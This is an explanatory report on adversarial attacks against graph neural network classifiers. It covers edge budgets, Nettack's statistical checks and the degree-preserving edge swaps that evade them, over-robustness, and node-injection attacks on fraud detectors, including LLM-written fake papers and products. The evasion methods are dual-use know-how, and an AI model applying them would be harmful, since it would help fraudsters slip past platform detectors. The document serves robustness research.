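An attacker using RWCS does not strictly need the whole graph, because a node's score depends only on the nodes within $L$ links of it and on their degrees. With $L = 2$, an attacker could compute the score of an account they control from the friend lists of its friends and the friend counts of their friends, if the platform makes these public. The experiments used $L = 4$, which would extend the search two links further, and on a social network that can include a very large number of accounts.

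## Does a limit on edge changes keep an attack unnoticeable and the true label unchanged?

Nearly every attack described so far works within a limit, usually on the number of edges changed. Such a limit can serve three purposes. It can keep the changes few, which matters if each one uses up some of the attacker's resources. It can also keep them hidden from the operator, or ensure that the correct label stays the same, so that a new prediction is a mistake.

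On images, a limit of a few grey levels per pixel serves all these purposes fairly well. On graphs, a limit on edge changes can serve one purpose without serving the others. A moderator may immediately spot a single new friendship with a notorious spammer. An attacker can also rearrange thousands of friendships without altering the statistics that researchers usually check. If an account with two friends gains five more from another community, an analyst might reasonably conclude that it belongs to that community.

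### What an edge budget permits

A global budget caps changes in the whole graph, often at a few per cent of its edges. A per-node budget caps the changes for each target, either at a fixed number or in proportion to the target's degree. Nettack's experiments allowed up to d + 2 changes for a target of degree d.

A small global budget can still allow drastic changes to individual nodes. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) uses Cora as an example. Its version of Cora has 5,278 edges, so a 5% budget allows 263 changes anywhere in the graph. Papers in Cora have 3.9 links on average, so 263 deletions could remove every link from about 67 average papers.

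Per-node budgets prevent this concentration but are proportionally large for nodes with few links. With a budget of degree plus two, an attacker can replace both links of a paper that has only two. Most papers in Cora have two to five links, so this case isn't rare.

### Checks on the shape of the graph

Zügner and colleagues recognised that a budget alone might not keep an attack unnoticeable, and added two statistical checks to Nettack. In their survey, Chen and colleagues write the general form of such a check as $Q(G', G) < \epsilon$, where $Q$ measures how much the altered graph $G'$ differs from the original $G$.

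Nettack's check on edges concerns the degree distribution, which says how many nodes have one link, how many have two, and so on. In many real networks it roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree $d$ is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. For a graph $G$, let $\mathcal{D}_G$ be the list of all degrees of at least $d_{\min}$. Nettack estimates the exponent as

$$\alpha_G \approx 1 + |\mathcal{D}_G| \left[\sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}_G} \log \frac{d}{d_{\min} - \frac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}.$$

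It fits one exponent to the original degrees, another to the altered degrees, and a third to both lists combined. If $l(\mathcal{D})$ is the log-likelihood of a list of degrees under its own fitted exponent, the test statistic is

$$\Lambda = 2\,l(\mathcal{D}_G) + 2\,l(\mathcal{D}_{G'}) - 2\,l(\mathcal{D}_G \cup \mathcal{D}_{G'}).$$

$\Lambda$ is close to zero when one exponent fits both graphs as well as a separate exponent for each would. Nettack permits an edge change only if $\Lambda < 0.004$.

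Zügner and colleagues chose this threshold to be strict. The test would reject 95% of pairs of samples drawn independently from the same power law. But the altered graph is a copy of the original with nearly every degree unchanged, so $\Lambda$ starts at zero and a few edits move it only slightly. The test is therefore less strict for altered graphs than for independent samples.

The check on features concerns combinations that would look odd, such as two words that have never appeared in the same paper. Let $S_u$ be the features node $u$ already has, let $E_{ij}$ be 1 if features $i$ and $j$ occur together somewhere in the original data, and let $d_j$ be the number of features that occur together with $j$. Nettack may add feature $i$ to node $u$ only if

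$$\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} > \sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is half of the largest value the left side could take. Dividing by $d_j$ reduces the influence of common words that appear alongside almost everything. Nettack may remove features freely, since removal creates no new combinations.

On papers about neural networks, the constrained attack favoured words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian", while the unconstrained attack favoured words such as "efforts" and "david". The constrained choices are harder to notice, but this approach is limited because they also make the paper look more like one about probabilistic models, another class in the dataset.

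Two later proposals concern which nodes link to which. Degree assortativity is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge, and is high when well-connected nodes link mainly to each other. In 2021, Li, Xie and colleagues proposed measuring how much an attack changes this correlation, but they set no limit on the change. According to Gosch and colleagues, every attack in that study changed it by at most a few per cent, and by less than 1% on Cora and Pubmed, while remaining very effective.

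Chen, Yang and colleagues, in their 2022 work on node injection, instead compared each node's features with those of its neighbours. They define the homophily of node $u$ as

$$h_u = \cos\left(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}},\; X_u\right),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(u)$ is the set of $u$'s neighbours. The cosine is 1 when the node's features and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features point in the same direction, and 0 when they have nothing in common. Injection attacks tend to give new nodes features unlike those of the nodes they attach to, which produces a group of unusually low values that the original graph does not contain. The attack objective that Chen, Yang and colleagues proposed, HAO (harmonious adversarial objective), makes the attacker keep homophily close to its original level while doing as much damage as possible.

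### Rewiring a graph without changing any degree

The degree checks cannot detect edge swaps that preserve every node's degree. If an attacker replaces any two edges, $(i,j)$ and $(u,v)$, with $(i,v)$ and $(u,j)$, each of the four nodes loses one link and gains one, so no degree changes. The original and altered lists of degrees are identical, so a single exponent fits them as well as two, and $\Lambda$ is exactly zero.

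Suppose two fraudulent accounts, each with the value 0.9, are friends only with each other, and so are two ordinary accounts, each with the value 0.1. The averaging model from the earlier examples, which flags accounts above 0.5, computes 0.9 for both fraudulent accounts and 0.1 for both ordinary ones. After one swap, each fraudulent account is friends only with an ordinary one, so all four averages are 0.5 and the model flags none of the accounts.

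An attacker can repeat this swap, always pairing an edge inside one class with an edge inside the other. This turns a network whose links mostly join nodes of the same class into one whose links mostly join different classes, without changing its degree distribution. Swapping randomly chosen pairs for long enough destroys the original structure. Each swap takes two deletions and two additions, so a budget limits the number of swaps, but 263 changes on Cora still allow 65 swaps, which could replace a link for as many as 260 papers.

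Degree assortativity offers little more protection. It stays the same if $i$ has the same degree as $u$, and $j$ the same as $v$, as in the fraud example, where all four accounts have one friend each. An attacker can find many such pairs in a large network where most nodes have few links.

HAO's constraint is harder to evade because it involves node features. However, it was designed for injected nodes, and Chen, Yang and colleagues found that adding and deleting edges between existing nodes barely affects the distribution of homophily. Gosch and colleagues also argue, informally and without proof, that an attacker could get around the constraint. Classes overlap in their features, so a large graph contains many nodes that belong to one class but resemble another. If the attacker links the target only to nodes from the other class that resemble the target's own class, the target's homophily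 should barely change.

### A definition that includes the correct answer

Gosch and colleagues therefore set out to test directly whether the correct label survives. They compare the model $f$ with a reference classifier $g$, which gives the best available answer for any version of the graph. For a target node $v$ that $f$ and $g$ classify alike on the original graph, an altered graph within the budget has four possible outcomes:

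| | Model changes its answer | Model keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference keeps its answer** | adversarial example | correct |
| **Reference changes its answer** | correct, if there are only two classes | over-robust example |

An adversarial example thus requires $f(G)_v = g(G)_v$, $g(G')_v = g(G)_v$ and $f(G')_v \neq g(G)_v$. The usual definition omits the condition on $g(G')$. An over-robust example is the opposite failure, in which $g(G')_v \neq g(G)_v$ but $f(G')_v = f(G)_v$, so the model's prediction stays the same when it should change.

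Both failures matter because a model can avoid one and still have the other. A model that always gives the same answer has no adversarial examples, since no attack can change its predictions, so it gets a perfect score on any conventional robustness test. But it is over-robust wherever an attacker can change the correct answer.

Whether robustness reduces accuracy also depends on the definitions. Gosch and colleagues prove that it need not do so when classifying a node newly added to the graph. If the most accurate possible classifier is used as the reference, it has neither adversarial nor over-robust examples, so it is optimal in both accuracy and robustness. The proof assumes that the available models include such a classifier, and the paper leaves open whether common GNNs are expressive enough. Under the usual definition, accuracy and robustness conflict because a model that never changes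 its answer within the budget must make an error whenever the correct answer changes.

### Graphs with a known best answer

Nobody has a perfect reference classifier for real networks, so Gosch and colleagues generated graphs whose rules they knew. Their contextual stochastic block model assigns each node to one of two classes with equal probability and draws its features from a bell curve centred on the class mean. It then links each pair of nodes with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't. With 1,000 nodes, $p = 0.63\%$ and $q = 0.15\%$, a node has about 3.2 neighbours from its own class and 0.7 from the other, as in Cora.

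$K$ sets the distance between the two class means, in standard deviations, and so determines how well the features alone predict a node's class. The best classifier that uses only features is right 50.8% of the time when $K = 0.1$, which is little better than guessing, and 99.3% of the time when $K = 5$, so the links hardly matter at that value.

The reference is the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class given the node's features, its links and the labels of all the other nodes. Suppose a node has $s$ links to nodes of class $a$ and $o$ links to nodes of class $b$. If the classes are equally large, the log-odds in favour of $a$ are

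$$F + (s - o)\log\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)} \approx F + 1.44\,(s - o),$$

where $F$ is the evidence from the features. Each link multiplies the odds of the linked class by about 4.2. Adding a link to the other class shifts the log-odds by the same amount as deleting one within the node's own class, and Gosch and colleagues prove that these are the fastest ways to change the Bayes classifier's answer.

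If a node has two neighbours, both from its own class, its links alone give odds of about 18 to 1 (95%) that it belongs to that class. If an attacker adds three links to nodes in the other class, the odds become 4.2 to 1 against, a probability of 19%. The budget of degree plus two would have allowed a fourth change.

Features can outweigh the added links. For a node whose features are exactly average for its class, $F$ is $K^2/2$. When $K = 1$, $F$ is 0.5, equivalent to about a third of a link, and the correct answer still changes. When $K = 2$, $F$ is 2, which keeps the original class ahead after three added links but not after four. When $K = 3$, $F$ is 4.5, equivalent to about three links.

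To see how often this happens, Gosch and colleagues linked each target node to as many nodes of other classes as its budget allowed, then ran the Bayes classifier again. The table gives the share of nodes whose correct label changed.

| Budget per node | $K = 0.5$ | $K = 1$ | $K = 2$ | $K = 3$ | $K = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 change | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 changes | 31.2% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
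| 3 changes | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 changes | 73.0% | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Degree | 60.0% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Degree plus 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The last row follows from the formula. If the attacker adds two more links than the node already has, other-class links must outnumber own-class links by at least two, so the label can stay the same only if the node's features have log-odds above 2.88.

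The percentages count nodes whose correct label the attacker could change, not those whose correct label an attack did change. An attack that stops after fooling the model with one link may leave the correct label unchanged. But attackers in experiments often use the whole budget. When Gosch and colleagues let Nettack make as many changes as a node's degree plus two on graphs with $K = 1$, it changed the correct label of 90.1% of nodes.

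This casts some doubt on results that use the same budget, including Nettack's near-total success against the GCN on Cora-ML. In some of those cases, the model's new prediction may have fit the node's altered neighborhood. The number of such cases is unknown because the artificial graphs match the links in Cora but not its seven classes or its word features.

### When the label is a fact about the world

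When edge changes alter the Bayes classifier's answer, they change the best conclusion that can be drawn from the graph, but the node itself can stay the same. A fraudulent account remains fraudulent whoever its owner befriends, and a paper on neural networks is still about neural networks after somebody adds three false citations to its record.

An attack that causes semantic change is still harmful, because the operator of a social network loses money to a missed fraudster whether or not the altered graph still points to fraud. The distinction matters for deciding what to fix. If the graph still points to fraud and the GNN misses it, a better model could catch the account. If the graph now points to an ordinary user, no model that relies on it can be expected to catch the account, and the operator needs other information, such as which friendships are recent or who requested them.

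In other cases the operator wants the model's answer to change. Gosch and colleagues mention an attacker who takes over a genuine user's account and uses it for malicious activity. The account's new links are then real evidence of that activity, and a model that still classifies the account as ordinary is wrong.

### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

Conventional tests count how many changes a model withstands before its answer flips. Gosch and colleagues divide this number by the node's degree and average over nodes to get $R(f)$. They also compute $R(f,g)$, which stops counting once the correct answer changes, and define over-robustness as

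$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

If a model's prediction for a node stays the same through four edge changes but the node's true label changes at the third, only the first two changes count as useful robustness. The other two, half of the measured robustness at that node, are over-robustness.

They tested six kinds of GNN against two sorts of attack, one deliberately weak and the other stronger. The weak attack links the target to the other-class nodes whose features are most like its own. A GNN that is not given the neighbours' labels is likely to mistake these nodes for members of the target's class, whereas the Bayes classifier is given the labels. The stronger attacks included Nettack. The table gives the over-robustness when the attack budget equals each node's degree. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is an ordinary neural network that ignores links.

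| Model | Weak attack, $K = 0.5$ | Nettack, $K = 0.5$ | Weak attack, $K = 2$ | Nettack, $K = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 30.3% | 11.4% | 14.1% | 0.8% |
| GAT | 29.2% | 15.1% | 15.7% | 5.4% |
| GraphSAGE | 32.3% | 17.7% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| MLP | 35.6% | 26.4% | 19.3% | 19.2% |
| Label propagation | 13.7% | 5.4% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9% | 3.6% | 10.3% | 0.5% |

Edge changes never affect the MLP, so it scores what a model that withstood the entire budget would score. Against the weak attack, the GNNs scored close to this. When Nettack attacked graphs with fairly informative features, over-robustness nearly vanished for the GCN, because Nettack usually flipped the GCN's answer before the correct answer changed. The same GCN can therefore be too sensitive to well-chosen edge changes and not sensitive enough to others.

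Gosch and colleagues also used these measurements to test Nettack's degree check. They generated a second family of graphs with a power-law degree distribution and ran Nettack with and without the check, under all six budgets. The measured over-robustness was almost the same either way, so preserving the degree distribution did not noticeably help to preserve the label.

### Giving the model its neighbours' labels

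Label propagation reduces over-robustness by supplying some of the missing information. It starts from a table $Y$ with a 1 for each known label and repeatedly computes

$$F^{t} = \alpha D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2} F^{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,Y,$$

which spreads the labels along the links while pulling each labelled node back towards its own label. The setting $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. To combine this with a GNN, Gosch and colleagues fill the rows of $Y$ that belong to unlabelled nodes with the GNN's predicted probabilities. If an attacker links the target to several other-class nodes that resemble it, their labels now count against the target's original class.

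With $K = 0.5$, adding label propagation raised the GCN's accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1%, close to the Bayes classifier's 90.3%. Robustness to real adversarial examples often rose too when the links were informative. With $K = 3$ or more, where the features alone are nearly enough to classify a node, adding label propagation lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

These gains come from a favourable setting, since every node in the artificial training graph had a label. In the standard Cora experiment, only 140 of 2,708 papers have one. Gosch and colleagues also tested real citation networks, including with 20 labelled training papers per class. In those tests, label propagation reduced the largest numbers of changes the GCN withstood, while accuracy stayed similar.

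### What artificial graphs can't settle

The evidence for over-robustness on real networks is indirect because they have no reference classifier. On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues linked each target paper to the most similar papers of one other class until the GCN's prediction changed. For papers with a single link, this took a median of more than ten added links. Most test papers withstood several times as many added links as they originally had, whereas on the artificial graphs with $K \le 3$ the correct class changed, on average, after at most as many edge changes as the node had links.

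Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most robust quarter of these predictions are over-robust and that successful attacks mostly exploit the least robust quarter. This is plausible, but an informative text could also justify keeping the original label. For example, a paper whose abstract is entirely about neural networks should perhaps keep the label "neural networks" even after an attacker adds ten unusual citations.

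The block model is also simple in that it has only two classes and generates each link independently once the labels are fixed, whereas friends in real social networks tend to share other friends. It also doesn't produce the small number of very well-connected nodes found in many networks. The second family of graphs does, and the models showed comparable over-robustness there. But in that family each new node gets a preset number of links, two in the experiments, so the new nodes used for testing don't represent the graph well.

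The most secure conclusion is therefore that a few edits can change a node's correct label when nodes have few links and those links carry much of the information about their class. The exact percentages are less secure because they depend on $K$, which real datasets do not specify.

### Budgets as a yardstick

Researchers can answer that an edge budget is meant to give everyone the same limit for comparing models and attacks, not to guarantee an unchanged label. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* uses budgets in this way, with no other constraint on the attacker. An attack on all test nodes together may change up to 5% of the edges after training or 2.5% before training. An attack on a single node may change as many edges as the node has links.

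The results of Gosch and colleagues support this defence. When the attack was strong enough, models ranked in the same order whether or not the measure accounted for changes in the correct label. With weak attacks, the ranking could change considerably, because a high score might then reflect insensitivity to links in general.

So a budget is useful for comparing how well models hold up, provided that the attack is strong, but resisting every attack within the budget is a less suitable goal. At $K = 1$, a budget equal to the node's degree lets an attacker change the correct label of 55.4% of nodes. A model that resisted every such attack would be wrong, after the attack, about all of those nodes it had originally classified correctly. The MLP does resist every such attack because it ignores the graph, so ranking models by robustness alone would favor it, even though it classified only 64.6%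 of nodes correctly on the clean graphs, compared with 81.2% for the GCN.

Smaller budgets reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Changing one edge altered the correct label of 9.1% of nodes at $K = 1$ and 1.9% at $K = 3$, so most successful one-edge attacks on such graphs would be true adversarial examples.

### Tasks whose true answer can be computed

For some graph tasks, an exact algorithm can compute the true label after every change, so there is no need to assume that it stayed the same. Dai and colleagues used such a task when they attacked models that count connected components. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Campi, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) studied models that count small patterns, such as triangles, in a graph.

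An edge change affects only the patterns that contain both of its ends, so the attacker can update the count by examining a small neighbourhood. For example, adding an edge between two nodes creates one triangle for each neighbour they share. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the number of patterns in this neighbourhood before the change and $\mathcal{C}'$ the number after. The new total is the old total plus $\mathcal{C}' - \mathcal{C}$, so the attacker can calculate whether the correct answer has changed.

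This allows three precise limits on the attacker, each combined with an edge budget:

- The attacker may make any edge change, and the model must give the new correct count.
- The count must stay the same, although one pattern may disappear while another forms elsewhere.
- Exactly the same sets of nodes must form the pattern before and after.

An attack counted as successful if the model's rounded answer was right before the change and wrong afterwards, and its error more than doubled. The doubling rule excludes graphs that the model had almost got wrong already.

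Campi and colleagues trained two models, PPGN and I²-GNN, on artificial graphs of 30 nodes. For each trained model, they attacked 100 graphs on which its count was correct. The table gives the success rate averaged over budgets from 1% to 25% of the edges. A chordal cycle is a ring of four nodes with one diagonal.

| Pattern | Model | Any change | Same count | Same patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
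| Triangle | PPGN | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| Triangle | I²-GNN | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Ring of four | PPGN | 95% | 92% | 85% |
| Ring of four | I²-GNN | 88% | 76% | 66% |
| Chordal cycle | PPGN | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| Chordal cycle | I²-GNN | 72% | 41% | 38% |

I²-GNN can in theory count any pattern of four nodes, yet it failed on many graphs in which the patterns had not changed. A change in the true label therefore cannot explain those failures. They are clear evidence that a trained GNN can be brittle, although the graphs were small and artificial, and ordinary algorithms already solve the task.

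The choice of limit also affected the success rate, which fell from 72% to 41% for I²-GNN on chordal cycles when the number of chordal cycles had to stay the same. Part of the drop may be because the attack had fewer edits to choose from, but the 72% also includes cases where the correct count changed and the model failed to predict the new count. In node classification, where no algorithm can recompute the label, a single success rate can include both errors caused by brittleness and justified changes in prediction.

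## What can an attacker on a real platform actually change?

An outsider on a social network can open accounts, write what they like on them and send friend requests, but can't delete a friendship between two strangers or rewrite a stranger's profile without first breaking into an account. Most of the attacks described so far nevertheless let the attacker add or remove any link in the graph. Citation networks restrict outsiders in a similar way. *TDGIA* points out that changing a paper's citations after publication is very difficult, but publishing a fake paper that cites it is relatively easy.

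Node injection fits these limits better because it needs only new nodes and their links. In the first averaging example, a fraudster and two friends had an average of 0.60, above the threshold of 0.5. Suppose the fraudster opens a second account that never advertises anything, and befriends it. The average drops to 1.8/4 = 0.45, slightly lower than the 0.475 from befriending an ordinary user. The bigger advantage is that the fraudster controls both ends of the link, so no stranger has to accept a request. An attacker who wants the model to misjudge a stranger's account would still need that stranger to accept.

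### Choosing the links, then the features

An injection attack has to decide where each new node attaches and what features it carries. *TDGIA* settles the links first, with the help of a surrogate model trained on the known labels. It looks for targets that one new neighbour would affect most. That neighbour's weight is about $1/\deg(v)$ in an averaging model and $1/\sqrt{\deg(v)\,d}$ in a GCN, where the target has $\deg(v)$ links and the new node has $d$. The attacker doesn't know which kind of model the operator uses, so the attack combines the two with constants $k_1$ and $k_2$:

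$$\lambda_v = \frac{k_1}{\sqrt{\deg(v)\,d}} + \frac{k_2}{\deg(v)}.$$

A target with two links scores 25 times as high as one with fifty on the averaging term, and five times as high on the GCN term. The attack also favours targets that the surrogate still classifies confidently, so it uses fewer links on nodes that it has already made the surrogate misclassify.

Gradient descent on the surrogate then sets the new nodes' features. It minimises the average over all targets of

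$$\max(r + \ln p_v,\ 0)^2,$$

where $p_v$ is the surrogate's probability for the target's original label and $r$ is a setting. This loss is zero once $p_v$ falls to $e^{-r}$, so a target that the attack has thoroughly misled no longer influences the features. To keep each feature within a permitted range, the attack writes it as the midpoint of the range plus half the range times $\sin x$, and adjusts $x$ freely. It injects the nodes in batches and repeats both steps for each batch.

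The main test used the citation network from the 2020 KDD Cup, which has 659,574 papers. The contest let the attacker add 500 papers with up to 100 links each, but many defenders discarded nodes with close to 100 links, so the experiment capped each added paper at 88. This allowed 44,000 links in total to 50,000 test papers. The attack lowered the average accuracy of the contest's twelve best defences from 68.6% to 60.5%, with the most robust defences given the most weight. The best attack entered in the contest had lowered it by 3.7 points. Choosing links by $\lambda_v$ almost doubled the damage compared with spreading them evenly over the targets.

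### A gang against a fraud detector

Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated gangs that try to get all their fraudulent nodes past a detector together. Such a gang might post fake reviews under several names, spread false news through fake accounts, or work with doctors and insurance agents to obtain false diagnoses. The experiments used three networks:

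- **GossipCop-S** has 16,488 news articles. A link joins two articles that several of the same users tweeted.
- **YelpChi** has 45,900 reviews.
- **LifeIns** has 122,792 claims from an anonymous insurance company, linked by relationships that experts defined.

Choi and colleagues grouped fraudulent nodes into gangs by their metadata or relations. The attacker knows the original graph and some labels, and trains a surrogate model. In this report's terms, this is a grey-box evasion attack, though Choi and colleagues call it black-box.

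Earlier injection attacks usually add fake nodes one at a time, give each the same number of links, and generate features and links in separate steps. The new attack, MonTi, generates everything at once:

1. It scores the nodes near the gang and keeps the most promising ones as candidates for links.
2. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, processes the gang's nodes, the candidates and a random starting vector for each fake node. The representation it computes for each can draw on all the others.
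3. MonTi computes the fake nodes' features from these representations. Continuous features stay between the smallest and largest values in the data. For yes/no features, each fake node gets as many "yes" values as an average real node has.
4. It computes the links from the same representations. Every fake node gets one link to the gang, and the remaining links go to the highest-scoring pairs, so one fake node may have many links and another only a few.

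Training lowers the amount by which the surrogate's fraud score exceeds its benign score, averaged over the gang.

The number of fake nodes is 5% of the total number of nodes in the gang and its direct neighbours on GossipCop-S and YelpChi, and 20% on LifeIns, with a minimum of one and a cap for large gangs. The fake nodes can average up to about 47 links each on GossipCop-S, 84 on YelpChi and 7 on LifeIns.

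The table shows the share of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that each detector classified as benign when the attacker used an ordinary GCN as the surrogate. The three detectors are GNNs built to catch fraudsters who hide among ordinary users. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN learn which neighbours to use, while GAGA combines neighbours in groups.

| Network | Detector | No attack | Best earlier attack | MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
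| GossipCop-S | CARE-GNN | 48.0% | 60.7% | 88.4% |
| GossipCop-S | PC-GNN | 55.6% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| GossipCop-S | GAGA | 21.7% | 25.8% | 41.3% |
| YelpChi | CARE-GNN | 29.8% | 34.8% | 55.6% |
| YelpChi | PC-GNN | 59.1% | 63.6% | 94.2% |
| YelpChi | GAGA | 28.0% | 28.8% | 29.6% |
| LifeIns | CARE-GNN | 16.4% | 18.3% | 18.6% |
| LifeIns | PC-GNN | 16.2% | 20.1% | 19.8% |
| LifeIns | GAGA | 15.7% | 23.4% | 27.3% |

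MonTi did far more damage than earlier attacks in five of the nine rows. On the insurance data, where fake nodes had few links, it gained only two to four points against CARE-GNN and PC-GNN. Some of the detectors were weak even without an attack. PC-GNN, for example, already missed 59% of the gangs' reviews on YelpChi. Giving the surrogate the same design as the victim didn't reliably help the attacker. With a PC-GNN surrogate, MonTi's result against PC-GNN on YelpChi fell from 94.2% to 69.9%.

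The attack worked better for larger gangs. On GossipCop-S, it raised CARE-GNN's error from 48% to 59% when a gang and its neighbours totalled at most ten nodes, and from 55% to 99% when they totalled more than a thousand.

A real gang would have trouble making these exact changes. On GossipCop-S, the attacker can't link two articles directly. Several accounts have to tweet both, and if those accounts tweet ten articles, they link every pair among the ten. In the insurance network, customers can't see other customers' claims or the 1,611 attributes the company records for each. A colluding insurance agent might see some of them.

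The fake nodes' features are also a difficulty, because MonTi's only constraint on them is to keep continuous values within a range. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues gave each fake node the features of a randomly chosen real node and let MonTi choose only the links. On GossipCop-S, this still raised CARE-GNN's error from 48% to 78%, compared with 89% for the full attack in the same test. It raised GAGA's error only from 22% to 26%, compared with 44%. This suggests that an attacker could cause most of the added error in CARE-GNN with material copied from real articles, while most of the added error in GAGA depended on invented features.

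### Vectors that no text produces

When nodes contain text, the operator's software converts each text into a vector, which the GNN takes as input. Most injection attacks choose this vector directly. An attacker on a real platform can only submit text, so they need to find text that the software will convert into a vector close to the one they want.

In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such texts exist. They used GTR, a pretrained language model that turns any text into a vector of length 1. Real texts produce only a small part of all such vectors, and nobody has described that part exactly. Lei and colleagues optimised attack vectors of length 1, converted them to text with Vec2Text, a program that can recover about two thirds of short ordinary texts from their vectors, and ran the new texts through GTR. On Cora, the average cosine similarity between the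 vectors they wanted and the vectors they got was only 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding HAO, the homophily objective described earlier, raised it to 0.67, but it also weakened the attack vectors, and the texts remained incoherent.

They also asked GPT-3.5, a large language model (LLM), to write harmful papers directly, without starting from vectors. One prompt asked for papers unlike their future neighbours, another for papers on unrelated subjects such as sport, and a third for papers that mix several of the dataset's topics. The table gives the GCN's accuracy under the most damaging version of each approach.

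| What the attacker injects | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.9% |
| Vectors | 31.1% | 38.3% |
| Incoherent text recovered from vectors | 65.8% | 58.6% |
| Readable text from a prompt | 80.8% | 75.4% |

On Cora, the attack cost the GCN 56 points with free vectors but only six with readable text.

Bag-of-words encoding, an older method, gives the attacker a better chance. It records which words from a fixed list occur in a text, so an attacker who knows the list can tell from a vector which words to use and which to avoid. The third attack in the paper, WTGIA, uses gradients to choose both sets of words, then has an LLM write a text to match. If the LLM is open, the attacker can also block the forbidden words while the model writes. If the LLM leaves out required words, WTGIA prompts it to correct the text, over several rounds.

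A simple formula shows why similarity checks don't stop this. Suppose the target uses $k$ words from the list, the fake text may use $m$, and the cosine similarity of the two must exceed $c$. The fake text can then include up to

$$m - c\sqrt{mk}$$

words typical of other classes, rounded down. With 50 words in each text and a threshold of 0.15, it needs to share only 8 words with the target and can take the other 42 from other classes. But a text has to make sense as well. Lei and colleagues found that the LLM left out a growing share of the required words as the list got longer. On Cora and Citeseer, the attack worked best when the texts had to use about 10% of the 500-word list.

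Two versions of WTGIA lowered accuracy on Cora from 86.5% to about 48% when the operator encoded text as bag-of-words, but the same texts lowered it only from 87.2% to about 78% when the operator used GTR. The attack therefore depends heavily on knowing how the operator encodes text. An operator can also ignore the links and classify each paper by its own text, which injected neighbours cannot affect. An LLM used this way classified 89.8% of papers correctly on PubMed but only 67.9% on Cora.

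### Having an LLM write for a particular target

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Black Box*, gave the LLM more guidance. Their attack, ATAG-LLM, injects products into networks built from Amazon data to try to make a GNN misclassify a chosen product. The attacker makes no queries but sees the graph and the texts, and has the true labels of 10% of the test products. The operator did not train on these labels, and none of these products are targets. The attacker trains a surrogate GCN on the labels to estimate which of the target's neighbours matter most to the prediction.

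A useful fake text should differ from the target $o$ and from those neighbours. ATAG-LLM scores a candidate text $a$ by

$$0.9\cos(x_o, x_a) + 0.1\sum_i w_i \cos(x_i, x_a),$$

where $x$ are the text vectors and $w_i$ is the importance of neighbour $i$. Lower scores are better. GPT-4o-mini writes six candidates under three kinds of instruction. It may have to stay away from the target's text, imitate sample texts that already score well, or weave together the content of those samples. All the instructions require the text to fit the shop's genre and categories, so a fake history book still reads like a history book. The attack keeps the candidate with the lowest score.

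The next table shows the share of targets misclassified after the attacker added five fake products per target, each with a single link. The products are books in Books-History and fitness products in Fitness-small. EGNNGuard is a GNN that ignores links between dissimilar nodes, and G²A2C is an attack that uses reinforcement learning.

| Attack | Injects | Books, GCN | Books, EGNNGuard | Fitness, GCN | Fitness, EGNNGuard |
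|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | vectors | 40% | 17% | 39% | 5% |
| G²A2C | vectors | 24% | 27% | 50% | 23% |
| WTGIA | text | 17% | 14% | 9% | 4% |
| LLM without guidance | text | 26% | 29% | 33% | 50% |
| ATAG-LLM | text | 25% | 33% | 73% | 79% |

Against the GCN on Books-History, ATAG-LLM was 15 points behind the best vector attack and no better than unguided LLM text. In the other three columns it did better than both vector attacks. Vectors still give an attacker at least as many options as text, because anyone who can inject any vector can inject the vector of ATAG-LLM's own text. In those three columns, the vector attacks must therefore have failed to find the strongest vectors, perhaps because they relied on surrogates trained on few labels. These results don't contradict the large loss that Lei and colleagues measured, but they show that readable text can be effective.

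The links are again harder to obtain than the text. In these networks, a link between two products means customers often buy or view them together, so a seller who lists a fake product also has to generate those purchases or views. Five new links are also a lot for a fitness product, which has about eight on average. When Lyu and colleagues didn't allow fake products to link to the target, the attack's success rate against the GCN on Fitness-small dropped from 73% to 32%.

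### Copying text that already exists

*GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) presents an attack designed for GNNs that receive their text vectors from an LLM. For each fake node, the attack picks a class and copies the features of an existing node in that class. The attacker doesn't have to find a text that fits the vector, because the copied vector already matches a real one. However, a platform could look for duplicates.

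The attacker needs the victim model's class probabilities, but no surrogate or training labels. For each fake node, a genetic algorithm like EvA's keeps 30 candidates, each a set of links and a class, and improves them over 50 generations. It scores a candidate by how much the fake node changes the model's confidence on nodes within two links of it, plus the fake node's PageRank, a proxy for its influence on the wider graph. Changes in confidence count in either direction, so a candidate can score well by making the model more certain of correct answers. Once the fake nodes are in place, the operator retrains the model on the altered graph.

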